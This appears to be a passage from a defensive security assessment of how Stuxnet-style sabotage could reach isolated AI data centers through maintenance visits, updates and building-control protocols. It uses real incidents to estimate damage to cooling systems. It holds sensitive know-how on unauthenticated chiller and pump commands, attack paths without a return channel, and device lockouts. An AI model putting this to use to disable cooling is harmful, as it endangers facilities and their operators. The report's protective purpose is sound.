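*Revealed* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported that in 2004 the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help. The AIVD had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He gathered information that the attackers used to develop the malware, and later brought the malware in on a USB stick. Modderkolk's newspaper, de Volkskrant, published the story in the Netherlands, and NL Times summarized it in *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019). According to Dark Reading's *Iranian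 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility*, the engineer either used the stick himself or infected the computer of another engineer, who unknowingly carried the code in.

In January 2024 de Volkskrant revised the story and named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked for a transport company in Dubai and had an Iranian wife. According to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage*, the newspaper had spoken to dozens of people, including 19 who worked for the Dutch security services. In the new version, the malware was on water pumps that van Sabben had supposedly installed at Natanz, rather than on a USB stick.

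SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* reported Langner's reply that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet." He is right about an ordinary pump, which has no computer that could run the malware. The 2007 version needed a Windows machine and a Siemens project file. One guess is that the pump came with a control cabinet that contained a computer. Another is that the pump was only an excuse for a technician to visit with the laptop needed to connect it.

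The pump story is thinly sourced. SecurityWeek attributes it to one of de Volkskrant's sources, although the Dutch trade magazine Computable presented the pump as the most probable route. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, told the newspaper that the matter was still secret. In its written answer to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2024), the Dutch government refused to comment on any involvement, citing its legal duty of secrecy.

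There is better evidence that the Dutch had somebody in Iran. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) quoted a report in De Telegraaf that the AIVD had run a secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry, and had recently recalled an agent. The report appeared almost two years before VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet, so knowledge of the malware could not have shaped it. De Telegraaf described the person as one of the agents involved, so there may have been several, and the Iranian engineer and van Sabben could both have been among them. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* instead treats the 2024 report as a correction of the mole's identity, which is the simpler reading.

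Much of the apparent conflict between the accounts of the agent and the suppliers comes from treating different versions of Stuxnet as one. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports that Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident two weeks after a trip to Iran at the end of 2008. The attackers built the first speed-changing version in June 2009, so he could not have delivered it. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes the malware he reportedly planted as closing valves, which matches the 2007 version. It also credits the operation with destroying about a thousand centrifuges, but those losses date from late 2009 and early 2010.

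Zetter and Modderkolk had already proposed a similar division. According to their report, quoted in SecAlerts' *Secret Dutch Mole Aided CIA and Mossad Stuxnet Cyber Attack on Iran*, the mole stayed away after 2007 and the later versions entered through employees of the five companies. Cyber Daily suggests that the attackers may have made the malware spread by itself because they had lost their inside man. This would explain the more aggressive spreading even if the attackers cared about secrecy as much as before.

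The courier's name matters less to someone assessing another site than the kind of access he had. In each account, a person with an approved reason to be at Natanz brought in equipment or files that the plant had a use for. Background checks might catch a recruited agent, but they would miss an honest engineer with an infected USB stick.

### Whether an AI site is isolated at all

Many data center owners say their building controls have an air gap. Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) finds that genuine physical gaps are rare outside high-security settings such as military sites. Staff often cross the gap to share data for reporting, management and maintenance. They use USB devices, software interfaces between systems, and web portals that use a virtual private network (an encrypted connection over the internet). A site with such a portal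 is not physically isolated, however well the owner protects the login.

Manufacturers' support arrangements are a good place to look for such connections. According to Uptime Institute's *OT security* (2025), many building management systems and controllers rely on internet connections for remote support, training and updates, and software that predicts breakdowns often needs cloud access. For each machine on the equipment list, an assessor can ask how the manufacturer normally supports it, then check what the site does instead. If the site hasn't changed the normal arrangement, the connection is probably still there.

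Cable drawings won't show every link. According to the 2026 report, cameras, scanners and sensors typically use wireless or mobile networks. A manufacturer can also put a mobile modem inside a generator's control cabinet. To find these links, someone has to walk through the plant rooms and open the cabinets, preferably with a radio scanner.

### The crossings that remain

Even if the owner has removed all of these connections, people and objects still have to enter the data center, and some information has to leave. The table lists the main ways in and out, in roughly the order they begin. Contracts differ, so the second column shows the usual arrangement.

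| Crossing | Who controls it | Record it leaves | How an assessor finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Main contractor and the firms that build control cabinets | Purchase orders, delivery notes, factory test reports | Match controllers' serial numbers to orders and ask who held each one before installation |
| Commissioning | Commissioning firm and manufacturers' technicians | Test results, final copies of programs, list of accounts | Compare active accounts and network ports with the handover documents |
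| Controller updates | Manufacturer writes them; owner decides when to load them | Release notes, change approval, version number | Compare installed versions with approved changes |
| Chiller and switchgear servicing | Service contractor, under the owner's work permit | Service report, gate log, invoice | Match invoices to permits and gate entries |
| Diagnostic laptops | Technician's employer, unless the owner supplies them | Sometimes only a gate entry | Watch a service visit and note every device that connects |
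| Replacement parts | Supplier and whoever runs the spares store | Stock record, serial number, return slip | Compare the part in the cabinet with the stock record |
| Exported logs | Facilities staff, then the recipient | Transfer record, if staff keep one | Ask manufacturers, insurers and consultants what files they receive |

Construction and commissioning deserve more attention than they usually get in discussions of air gaps, because the network may not be isolated yet. Controllers arrive with software already on them. Contractors may use temporary internet connections while they work, and dozens of firms may have people in the same rooms. Malware that gets into a controller or workstation at this stage is already inside when the owner isolates the network, so it doesn't have to cross the air gap later.

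Commissioning is the period when engineers start the equipment, test it under load and adjust it until it works. They change controller programs so often that one more change attracts little notice. They also create temporary accounts. Uptime Institute's *Supply chain exploits* (2026) calls it a common mistake to leave accounts active, passwords unchanged and network ports connected after a supplier no longer needs them. It gives the example of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, where attackers in 2025 reportedly used a former supplier's login that still worked after several years. At an isolated site, an old password is useful only to someone with physical access to the network, such as a technician who returns for the yearly service, or to malware on that technician's laptop.

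The owner decides when to install an update but has little say over what it contains. Slides on the National Academies website describe an attack in which someone puts malicious code on a manufacturer's update server and customers then load it into their controllers. Checking an update's digital signature helps against tampering after the manufacturer signs it, but not if the attacker changed the file before then or stole the manufacturer's signing key. Stuxnet's drivers carried valid signatures from the hardware companies Realtek and JMicron because the attackers had obtained both companies' certificates.

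An owner could limit this risk by updating rarely. Each skipped update means one less delivery to the site, and a known flaw is harder to exploit when nobody can reach the device from outside. But malware that arrives by another route could still use the unpatched flaws, and a manufacturer may refuse to support old software. How often to update is a matter of judgment, and the owner should put the reasons in writing.

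Servicing is the closest match to what happened with the Iranian suppliers. A chiller technician may visit several customers in a week and plug the same laptop into the controllers at each. Although the site controls who enters, the technician's employer decides what is on the laptop, who else uses it and where it connects at night. Trade authors Schumacher and Ervin say that USB devices also leave air-gapped data center controls vulnerable when staff use them to install software.

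Data center operators don't seem very worried about attacks through third parties. In a 2025 survey cited in *Supply chain exploits*, only 21 percent rated them a top concern, and 18 percent did not regularly assess the risk. The survey covers data centers in general, and the owner of an isolated site would presumably be more careful. Still, that owner will often hire the same service companies as other operators, because few firms can repair a given make of large chiller or switchgear.

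Repairs move parts both into and out of the site. A new control board contains software, and it may arrive during a breakdown, when nobody wants to wait for an inspection. The failed board goes back to the manufacturer, possibly with the site's program and settings still in its memory. Owners who strictly control what enters the site may not think of this return as data leaving it.

Staff send logs out of the data center because a manufacturer needs them to diagnose a fault, or an insurer may ask for them after an incident. According to Uptime Institute, data center OT records can include device models, software versions, maintenance information and configuration settings. The attackers at Natanz reportedly needed an agent's visits to get this kind of information. If staff copy the logs to an office computer with a USB stick, they usually bring the stick back for the next batch, and it could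 carry malware in. A one-way gateway, whose hardware lets data pass only outward, removes the need to bring a stick back.

Newer cooling methods may add a path for malware inside the building, between the servers and their cooling. In a March 2026 pilot, the software company Phaidra worked with CoreWeave, Nvidia and Applied Digital to adjust cooling with AI before the chips got hot, which cut temperature spikes by 75 to 80 percent. According to the Uptime Institute's 2026 telemetry report, this probably requires a continuous two-way connection between the power ports on the server racks and the controller of the coolant distribution unit. An isolated site could run such a system without any outside link, but its servers constantly receive new software and data, and an infected delivery might reach the cooling through this connection.

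### Finding the deliveries nobody recorded

Comparing different departments' records is useful because they rarely agree. Suppose the finance office paid for four chiller services last year, the gate log shows three visits, and the facilities team approved laptops for two. The assessor can then ask about the specific visits that don't match. Controllers can be checked the same way. If a program was modified on a day with no approved change, either someone forgot the paperwork or the change was unauthorized.

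Stuxnet falsified what the engineering workstation displayed, so a list of program changes read from that workstation is weak evidence that nothing else changed. Invoices and gate logs are more trustworthy because Stuxnet could not alter them, but they contain little about what a visitor did with a laptop. Watching a service visit helps fill that gap. Technicians often have habits that aren't in any written procedure, such as keeping a personal USB stick with old versions of the configuration software because the current one is slow.

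A complete inventory also has to cover the files that outside companies hold. The firm that programmed the cooling plant probably has a copy of the program, and the engineers who designed the electrical system have the drawings. If these copies sit on ordinary office networks, an attacker can learn about the plant without going near it, even if the owner's air gap is strict, and can perhaps infect the next version of a project file before an engineer brings it on site.

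### Attacking without a return channel

A return channel is any means by which attackers can get information back from their malware and send it new instructions. Isolation removes the ordinary internet channel, which stops intruders who want to explore the network remotely by trial and error. It does much less against attackers who decide beforehand what the malware will do and write those decisions into the code, as Stuxnet's developers did.

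Stuxnet's control servers were useful mainly for infected computers outside the plant. Servers for the 2007 version were disguised as an advertising agency's website and could do little more than supply new code. Later versions reported a computer's name and whether it had Siemens control software, so the attackers would have known when they had reached an interesting machine at a supplier. To update computers without internet access, copies of the malware compared versions over the local network, and the newer replaced the older. One infected USB stick could therefore update every infected machine on an isolated network.

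Losing the return channel still makes an attack much harder. Attackers cannot explore the plant from inside, so they need accurate plans before they start. They also cannot experiment on the real equipment. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's view that Stuxnet's attackers had to build a working IR-1 cascade with real uranium hexafluoride to develop the valve attack. If a later change at the plant disables the code, attackers may not find out for months.

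Attackers also have less control over timing. They can program a date or a condition that the controller can measure, but they can't order a strike at short notice. A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI work over a year or two could accept the delay and uncertainty. Malware on an isolated network would be much less useful to a government that wanted the option of stopping a particular training run during a crisis, unless someone inside could trigger it. That government also couldn't call off the attack after a diplomatic agreement.

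Attackers can still get some information about what their malware does inside an isolated site. A courier can report what he saw. A service laptop that picks up a copy of the malware inside the site and later connects to the internet can deliver its log, weeks late. Effects may also be visible from outside. At Natanz, the inspectors' quarterly reports gave any reader a rough idea of how the plant was performing. No inspectors publish such figures for AI data centers, but the electricity supplier can see a site's consumption drop, and a company that loses weeks of training may have to explain the delay to its customers. A one-way gateway would stop attackers from sending instructions in through it, but anyone who gained access to the readings it exports could watch how the cooling system responded to the malware.

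## Listing what building controllers can command

The harm malware can do inside an isolated site depends on what the infected computer can command. An equipment list may include both a temperature display and a chiller controller, but only the controller can stop the cooling. An assessor therefore needs an inventory of the equipment that each device can read, adjust, start or stop.

### From a list of devices to a list of commands

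The assessor should start with an ordinary equipment inventory. *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends surveying the network and walking through the plant. It prioritizes 14 facts about each device, including its role, location, user accounts and communication protocols. Owners also need to know how each component helps monitor or control the physical process, and may have to inspect the equipment to find out. The 14 facts don't include the commands a device can send, so the assessor has to add a list of them.

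The most limited devices can only read values. A power-monitoring system collects voltage and current readings from meters around the building. If it can do nothing else, an attacker who takes it over can learn about the site and falsify the system's reports, but can't switch anything off.

Changing a setpoint is more serious. The chiller keeps running, but to a water temperature someone else chose. The power to start, stop or disconnect equipment is more serious still. The authority to reprogram a controller should be listed separately because it includes all the others. Whoever replaces the program can make the controller do anything its wiring allows.

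Product names don't reliably show what a device can control, since some "monitoring" devices have outputs that can switch equipment. The building management system's points list is more useful because it records every value the system reads or writes. The assessor can compare it with the wiring drawings and then test the doubtful entries during planned maintenance, with one person sending the command while another watches at the machine. Many pumps and fans also have a selector switch on the front of the cabinet. When it is set to manual, network commands usually have no effect.

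User permissions can also understate what the BMS can command. The BMS may hide the stop button from night-shift staff, but its server can still send the stop command. The inventory should record the commands the server can send, because malware on the server doesn't use the operator screen.

### Two cooling plants under one BMS

Consider an invented data center with two cooling plants, A and B. Either can cool the whole building, so the owner runs one and keeps the other ready. Each has its own chillers, pumps, pipes and electricity supply, and the mechanical drawings show no shared parts. The assessor's inventory looks like this:

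| Device | Reads | Changes setpoints | Starts, stops or disconnects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A controller | Plant A | Plant A | Plant A |
| Plant B controller | Plant B | Plant B | Plant B |
| Changeover controller | Both plants | None | Both plants |
| BMS server | Both plants | Both plants | Both plants |
| Power-monitoring server | Meters in both plants | None | Plant B's cooling tower fans |
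| Engineering workstation | All controller programs | Both, by reprogramming | Both, by reprogramming |

The changeover controller is a small PLC that starts one plant when the other fails, so it must be able to command both. The designers meant the power-monitoring server only to read. But a contractor later wired one of its meters to the fans in plant B to reduce electricity use at peak times, and nobody updated the drawings.

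Three of these six devices can stop both cooling plants, even though the owner paid for the second one so that no single fault could stop the cooling.

This matters even without an attacker. As a rough example, suppose each plant is out of action 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent. Both would then be out together 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If the changeover controller also malfunctions and stops both plants 0.1 percent of the time, that adds almost nine hours a year. The controller would then cause about 90 percent of the lost cooling, even though it is ten times as reliable as either plant. These averages don't apply to a deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses when both plants stop.

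Ordinary redundancy tests can miss this problem. A typical test switches off the BMS server and checks that the plants keep running under their own controllers. It doesn't check what happens when a working server sends both plants a stop command.

Giving each plant its own server would remove one shared point of control, but the two servers might still have the same flaws. The National Academies' *Challenges in Federal Facility Control System Cyber Security* (2023) points out that a limited number of suppliers serve all industries, so most facilities use similar devices with the same vulnerabilities. If the owner buys identical servers and programs both plants from one workstation, the same malware could affect both plants.

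Shared control prolonged a cooling failure at Alibaba Cloud's Hong Kong operation on December 18, 2022. According to a copy of the company's review on BestHub, a water shortage let air block the cooling circuit, which stopped four main chillers and then the backups. Staff had to add water and bleed out the air. The group-control logic then prevented them from starting a single chiller independently, which delayed the recovery further. Qu (2022), in *Alibaba cloud services unit’s review finds system breakdown a week ago*, reported that the outage lasted more than 24 hours at some customer sites. The failure was an accident that the control logic did not cause, but it suggests that the inventory should also list which controllers can prevent a machine from starting.

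### Commands without a check on the sender

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that devices exchange. BACnet, a protocol that dates from 1995, lets building equipment from different manufacturers work together. *BACnet Secure Connect* (Fisher, Isler and Osborne, 2019) reports that there are more than 25 million BACnet devices. Modbus, an older and simpler protocol, is common in power equipment and PLCs.

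In the traditional versions of both protocols, a command specifies which value to change and the new value, but contains no proof of who sent it. A controller that accepts changes over the network will act on any correctly formed command that reaches it. This made sense when the installer had put every device on the cable.

Zero Science Lab's *Breaking BACnet Protocol Stack Vulnerabilities* describes tests of six commercial building controllers. Anyone with access to their network could read the sensors, change setpoints and switch physical outputs on or off without a password, and the controllers did not log the changes. These commands are ordinary functions of the protocol. Brandstetter (2017), in *(in)security in building automation*, lists BACnet's standard services, which include writing values, deleting objects and managing devices remotely. An intruder who can use these services may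 not need to find a software flaw.

The inventory therefore needs to separate the commands a device is meant to send from those that controllers would accept from it. In the invented site, the power-monitoring server's software only reads meters, apart from the forgotten wire to the fans. But if that server shares a network with the chiller controllers, and they accept unauthenticated commands, malware on it could stop both plants. The server would then have nearly as much control as the BMS server. A firewall that allows only the readings it needs would prevent this.

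An intruder who only wants to stop a building's cooling may not need hidden PLC code like Stuxnet's, because the command that the operator's screen normally sends could be enough. The PLC's program would remain unchanged, so comparing it with a clean copy would show no difference.

This is a cruder attack than the one at Natanz. Staff would probably notice a stopped chiller within minutes, and some controllers reject changes from the network or soon overwrite them. Causing slow damage that looks like ordinary wear would take much more work. A chiller's built-in protections determine whether a false command could break it or only stop it.

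### What authenticated versions change

BACnet Secure Connect adds encryption and requires each device to prove its identity with a certificate, a digital file that is very hard to forge. Devices connect to a central hub, which passes messages between them. A laptop without a valid certificate could not join this network. The Modbus Organization's *Modbus Security* describes a similar scheme in which a certificate can also contain the sender's role. A controller could use that role to let the power-monitoring server read values but refuse its stop commands.

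Neither scheme protects the site from an infected BMS server that has a valid certificate. Chipkin's *BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet SC)* explains that the secure version changes how messages travel but not BACnet's functions. In the invented site, authentication could remove the power-monitoring server's unintended authority over the chillers, but the BMS server, changeover controller and workstation could still stop both plants.

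BACnet Secure Connect also adds its hub and certificate issuer to the inventory. If the hub fails, devices may lose contact with each other, so the standard requires them to support a backup hub. *Interfacing BACnet/IP and MS/TP to BACnet Secure Connect* notes that all devices must have certificates from the same issuer. Anyone who controls that issuer can admit a new device to the network.

Older equipment can stay in use behind a router that connects it to the secure network, and Chipkin reports that most sites adopt the new version this way. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the router does not protect the older cable from someone who can physically reach it. This matters at an isolated site, where an intrusion would likely come through a visitor or a visitor's laptop. The National Academies paper finds that the building security standards do not cover sensors and valve motors. IETF's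 *Security Protocol for Modbus Serial Link* (2025), an internet draft, was still proposing protection for Modbus over serial cable in December 2025.

Engineers have long known about these weaknesses. Holmberg analyzed the 2001 version of the protocol for the US standards agency NIST in *BACnet Wide Area Network Security Threat Assessment*. BACnet later gained security features, but Johnstone and Valli (2017) found in *Security Issues with BACnet Value Handling* that manufacturers rarely implemented them. Fisher and colleagues say earlier attempts at security failed because they departed from normal IT practice.

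Cost is a major reason the old versions survive. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarizes interviews that CISA published in February 2026 with operators in water, energy, transportation, chemicals and food. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Most of the operators found certificates difficult to manage, and some feared that an expired one would block a critical safety message. Building controls are also replaced only every 10 to 20 years, compared with 3 to 7 for IT equipment, according to HPAC Engineering's *Cybersecurity*.

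A new AI data center has an advantage because its owner can require authenticated equipment in the purchase contracts. But the owner of an isolated site would also have to issue and renew certificates without outside help, and authenticated devices can still have other flaws. *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation* (Marek, Oberli and colleagues, 2025) describes how invited security experts attacked a laboratory with 27 BACnet devices, some of which used the secure version. The experts found passwords that owners could not change and devices that malformed messages could crash. Marek and colleagues don't identify which products had which flaws.

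### What Claroty counted in data centers

Claroty's *State of CPS Security* gives an idea of how common these weaknesses are in working data centers. The company sells protection for industrial and building systems. It released the study on July 29, 2026, after analyzing 750,805 devices in what it describes as the world's biggest data center facilities. The percentages have different denominators:

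| Finding | Devices in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure devices one network step from a system with risky outbound internet connections | 174,577 | 18% |
| Power distribution units one step away | 6,486 | 41% |
| Heating, ventilation and cooling systems one step away | 3,695 | 33% |
| BMS devices one step away | 39,335 | 14% |
| BMS devices using insecure protocols | 66,395 | 88% |
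| BMS devices with outdated firmware (built-in software) | 66,395 | 40% |

The 18 percent is 32,157 of the 174,577 devices that Claroty classes as data center infrastructure, which includes power, cooling and fire protection equipment. Facilities Dive wrongly applied it to all 750,000 devices, and readers of the press release, Claroty (2026), could make the same mistake because it refers to nearly one in five "assets." Claroty also doesn't explain why it counts 39,335 BMS devices in one table and 66,395 in another.

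Few of the infrastructure devices were connected directly to the internet. Claroty found 993 and reports this as 0.4 percent, although 993 out of 174,577 is closer to 0.6 percent.

Claroty has a commercial interest in alarming results and does not explain how it chose the facilities, so its exact percentages may be unreliable. But its finding that most BMS devices use insecure protocols agrees with what CISA heard from operators in other industries.

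None of these figures measures an isolated site. At a site with no outside connections, the share of devices one step from a risky one would be zero. The protocol figure is more likely to apply, because isolated sites use much of the same equipment. Outdated firmware could be more common there, since someone has to carry in every update. Claroty also doesn't separate devices that only report a value from those that can stop a machine, so its study can't replace an inventory of what each device can command.

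### When the owner loses control

In October 2021 a German engineering firm asked the security company Limes Security for help after losing contact with hundreds of devices in an office building. The devices used KNX, a building automation standard common in Europe. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reported that attackers had got in through an unprotected internet connection, erased the programming of three-quarters of the devices and locked them with a password.

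The password was a KNX security feature meant to prevent unauthorized changes. The owner had never set one, so the attackers could set their own. They left no ransom note, and the devices kept no logs, so nobody could establish who they were or what they wanted.

The attackers made the building hard to use without having to break any machinery. Staff turned the lights on and off at the circuit breakers for several weeks. Eberstaller, one of the Limes investigators, adds in the presentation *House of Br1cks* that heating and ventilation also failed, and that a dentist in the building lost the compressed air for the equipment. The manufacturers considered the devices beyond recovery and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000.

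Limes eventually found the password in one device whose memory was not protected against reading. The attackers had used the same password on every device, so the firm could reprogram the building within 30 minutes. Recovery would have been much harder if each device had had a different password.

KNX has no central controller. The attackers needed only a network on which every device accepted the same change from anyone, rather than a shared machine like the BMS server in the invented site. Distributing control among many devices helps when one of them fails, but it did not help against this attack.

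A second firm contacted Limes that December after a similar attack. It believed that the attackers had used a network gateway that builders installed during construction and forgot to remove. The lockouts have continued since then. On July 15, 2026, CISA (2026) added the weakness to its list of weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit. Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026) reported that no software patch existed yet and that scans were finding more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable systems on the internet.

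The manufacturer ABB told customers in *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"* (2022) that they could very easily avoid such attacks by never making an installation directly accessible from the internet. That would have stopped the known cases. But CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023) warns that someone with physical access can lock a device in the same way even if it has no network connection. An air gap therefore doesn't rule out a lockout by a visitor or by malware on a technician's laptop.

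KNX is mainly a risk to lighting and ventilation, and a data center's large chillers and switchgear usually rely on other systems. An assessor should still find out whether any controller on the site lets a user set a password that the owner cannot reset. The KNX Association advises setting the password on every project and giving it to the building's owner, so an assessor can start by asking the owner to produce it.

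## Judging the damage possible through cooling controls

An intruder who controls the cooling can cause three kinds of harm. The servers may slow down or switch off. Heat may damage some of them. The cooling machinery may also break, which would keep the servers off until replacements arrive. An owner can recover from a shutdown in hours or days, but wrecked chillers could close part of the building for months. The assessor therefore has to judge which of these results each command in the inventory could produce.

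Sabotaging the cooling controls would most likely cause a shutdown, because servers have their own heat protection, which the controllers can't turn off. Attackers destroy machinery much less often, but they did so in May 2026 at a food plant in Israel by changing its refrigeration settings.

### How servers protect themselves

Processors continuously measure their own temperature. A chip that nears its limit lowers its clock speed, the rate at which it performs operations, to produce less heat. If the temperature keeps rising, the chip switches off. A server also has a small management computer on its circuit board that can shut down the whole machine, and large operators usually have software that can shut down a whole hall.

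An intruder in the BMS cannot change the limits inside the servers. That would require malware in the servers' built-in software, and a saboteur with that access would have little need to attack the chillers. Connecting the racks to the coolant distribution units, as in the Phaidra pilot, weakens this separation, so the assessor should check that the connection carries only readings and cooling commands.

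Overheating can slow an AI training run even if no chips switch off. The chips in a large run exchange results after every step, so each step takes as long as the slowest chip needs, and a few overheated racks can delay thousands of other chips. An attacker who made the cooling water slightly too warm might slow a run for weeks in a way that looked like poor maintenance. This would be the nearest equivalent to the prematurely worn rotors at Natanz. But liquid-cooled chips can often get several degrees warmer without slowing down, in which case a small change would have no effect. The staff running the job also get temperatures and clock speeds directly from the chips, so they would have a good chance of finding the cause.

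Other parts of a server are less well protected than its processors. Disks generally tolerate less heat, and network equipment and power supplies vary. Automatic shutdown can also come too late. In September 2018, lightning caused voltage swings at a data center in Microsoft's South Central US region, and the cooling stopped despite surge suppressors. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft publishes preliminary analysis major cloud outage* quotes the company's explanation that a thermal buffer in the cooling system kept temperatures down at first. When the buffer ran out, devices began to shut down automatically, but the temperature rose so quickly that some hardware failed first. According to TechTarget's *Learn from these Microsoft's Azure outage postmortem takeaways*, some systems took days to recover because of how Microsoft had built its cloud platform.

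Temperature limits also don't protect a server from leaks or condensation, which can ruin it even when it is cool. The assessor therefore needs to know which controller detects leaks, which one keeps the coolant warm enough to prevent condensation, and who can change their settings.

### How long the water can absorb the heat

When the chillers stop, the water in the pipes goes on absorbing heat for a while. The time this gives the staff depends on how much water there is, how warm it may become and how much heat the servers produce:

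time = mass of water × heat needed to warm 1 kilogram by 1 degree × permitted rise ÷ heat output

Suppose a site produces 10 megawatts (MW) of heat, has 100 cubic meters of circulating water and can let that water warm by 10 degrees C. The water weighs about 100,000 kilograms, and warming each kilogram by one degree takes about 4,190 joules. The water can therefore absorb about 4.19 billion joules. The servers produce 10 million joules a second, so the water reaches its limit in 419 seconds, or about seven minutes.

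This is an average for the whole loop, and warm water may reach the servers sooner. If the servers normally warm the water by 10 degrees, the 100 cubic meters go around the loop once in those same seven minutes. If half of the water is in the pipes that lead from the chillers to the servers, the servers keep getting cold water for about three and a half minutes before unchilled water arrives that is 10 degrees warmer.

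The engineering firm Cundall modeled a cooling failure at a liquid-cooled site and also found that a chiller's position mattered. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* reports that warmer water reached the chillers closest to the servers sooner than those in the middle of the ring of pipes. Even in the worst case, the water entering the coolant distribution units stayed within acceptable limits. Cundall compared the model with measurements from an October 2025 test, concentrating on the thermal stores, which hold a reserve of cooling for such failures. The result is encouraging for sites with a similar design, but it doesn't apply to sites with less stored water.

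An owner can gain time by storing more water or by producing less heat. In the example, another 300 cubic meters of chilled water would add about 21 minutes. If the staff paused the training run as soon as the chillers stopped, and this reduced the heat to 3 MW, the original 100 cubic meters would last about 23 minutes.

All these figures assume that the pumps are still running. If the pumps stop, the heat can't reach most of the 100 cubic meters, and only the liquid in the metal plates and hoses next to the chips warms up. If a 100-kilowatt rack contains 20 liters of liquid, then by the same formula that liquid warms by 10 degrees in about eight seconds.

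No operator can respond in eight seconds, so when flow is lost, only the servers' automatic protection can prevent damage. The likely result is still a shutdown, but a sudden one that loses all training progress since the last save. Assessors should therefore rank stopping a pump or closing a main valve above stopping a chiller in the inventory of commands.

### The voltage dip at Australia East

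A Microsoft outage in Sydney on August 30, 2023 shows how these protections work and how one of them can cause problems. Lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from the site, and the supply voltage dipped. According to Microsoft's final review, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, the dip shut down chillers for several data centers. Some restarted automatically, but 13 did not, so the night team had to go up to the roofs and restart them by hand, one building after another.

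The last five chillers served two adjacent data halls, which needed at least four chillers and had seven, five running and two spare. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* quotes Microsoft's preliminary review, which found that all five running chillers had faulted and only one spare had worked. The chillers hadn't restarted by themselves because their pumps never got the run signal that the chillers were supposed to send.

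When the team reached these five chillers, it could not restart them by hand either, because the water in their loop was already too warm. A chiller of this type will not start with very warm water, which could damage it. This safeguard prolonged the outage because the servers were still running and kept heating the water that had to cool before the chillers could start.

The table combines times from Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) and Data Center Dynamics.

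| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:41 | The voltage dips |
| 08:43 | Five chillers fail to restart |
| 10:30 | Monitoring detects storage and database failures |
| 11:15 | Several more attempts to restart the chillers have failed |
| 11:34 | Staff decide to shut down the equipment still running in the two halls |
| 12:12 | The chillers are running again |
| 13:30 | The halls are back to normal temperatures |
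| 15:10 | All the equipment has power again |
| 22:40 | Most services have recovered |

The staff spent almost three hours trying to restore the cooling with the servers still on. Once they decided to switch the servers off, doing so took 38 minutes. An inexpensive precaution is for the owner to decide in advance at what water temperature the staff should stop the servers, and to give the night shift the authority to do it.

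During the outage, heat also damaged storage hardware, according to the preliminary review, although some equipment had shut down automatically as the halls warmed. Technicians had to remove components and put them back one at a time to find the faulty ones, and they replaced several. Software problems, including the failure of a group of more than 250,000 databases, then delayed the recovery further. Microsoft did not finish restoring services until September 3, four days after a fault that had stopped the chillers for about three and a half hours.

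Microsoft concluded in its final review that the night team of three would have been large enough to restart the chillers in time if it had started with those that had the most heat to remove. In its preliminary review, Microsoft had called the team too small for such a large campus, and it temporarily increased the team to seven. Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data center operations in the Asia-Pacific region, said that the three were only the people available to reset chillers, and that others had been on site. He also thought that software should have restarted the chillers without anyone having to go to the roof.

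Microsoft changed the restart order and updated the chiller management system, which makes a similar accident less likely. An assessor should still add any chiller management system to the inventory, because software that can restart every chiller on a campus can probably stop them too.

The outage was an accident, and nobody has published evidence of an attack. Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer who also wrote the National Academies paper on building controls, raised the possibility of one in Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* (2023), arguing that five pump signals were extremely unlikely to fail at the same moment by chance. That would be a good argument if the failures had been independent, but one voltage dip hit all five chillers, and machines with the same control logic could easily react to it in the same way.

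Schumacher and Ervin go further and write that the sequence of failures "strongly suggests the possibility" of an attack. Schumacher is a sales executive at SIGA, which sells monitoring for industrial equipment. He and Ervin even treat the absence of suspicious behavior in the control systems as a warning sign, and by that standard almost any breakdown could be sabotage. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute told Data Center Dynamics that he had been involved in a similar incident. After a power problem, the spare equipment failed to take over, and the water soon became too warm for any chiller to start.

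Weiss has a better point when he says that an attacker could cause the same failure deliberately. He also says his private database of control-system incidents includes damaged chiller motors and servers ruined by heat. But outsiders can't check these cases, and he counts accidents as incidents, so the database isn't good evidence of how often attackers have caused this kind of damage.

### The destroyed compressors in Israel

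The best-documented case of attackers destroying cooling machinery comes from Profero, an Israeli company that investigates cyberattacks. A food producer, which Profero has not named, called the company in after an attack in May 2026. According to Profero's report, excerpted in ThreatCluster's *The War Between Wars*, cold rooms warmed up and food spoiled. The engineers expected to find a failed compressor, the machine that pumps refrigerant around a cooling system, but found that somebody had altered the refrigeration controllers.

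Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* summarizes Profero's findings. The attackers got into the company's networks with remote access software disguised as a Microsoft update. They then changed temperature settings and safety limits, took some valves out of automatic control, and replaced the central controller's login to lock out the engineers. They made these changes using functions the manufacturer had provided for technicians, without running malware on the controllers.

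On the older of the plant's two refrigeration systems, the attackers had only changed settings, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the attackers had also erased the configuration, which tells the controller what each of its wires is connected to. The engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel, compare it with the drawings and re-enter its connection, which took days.

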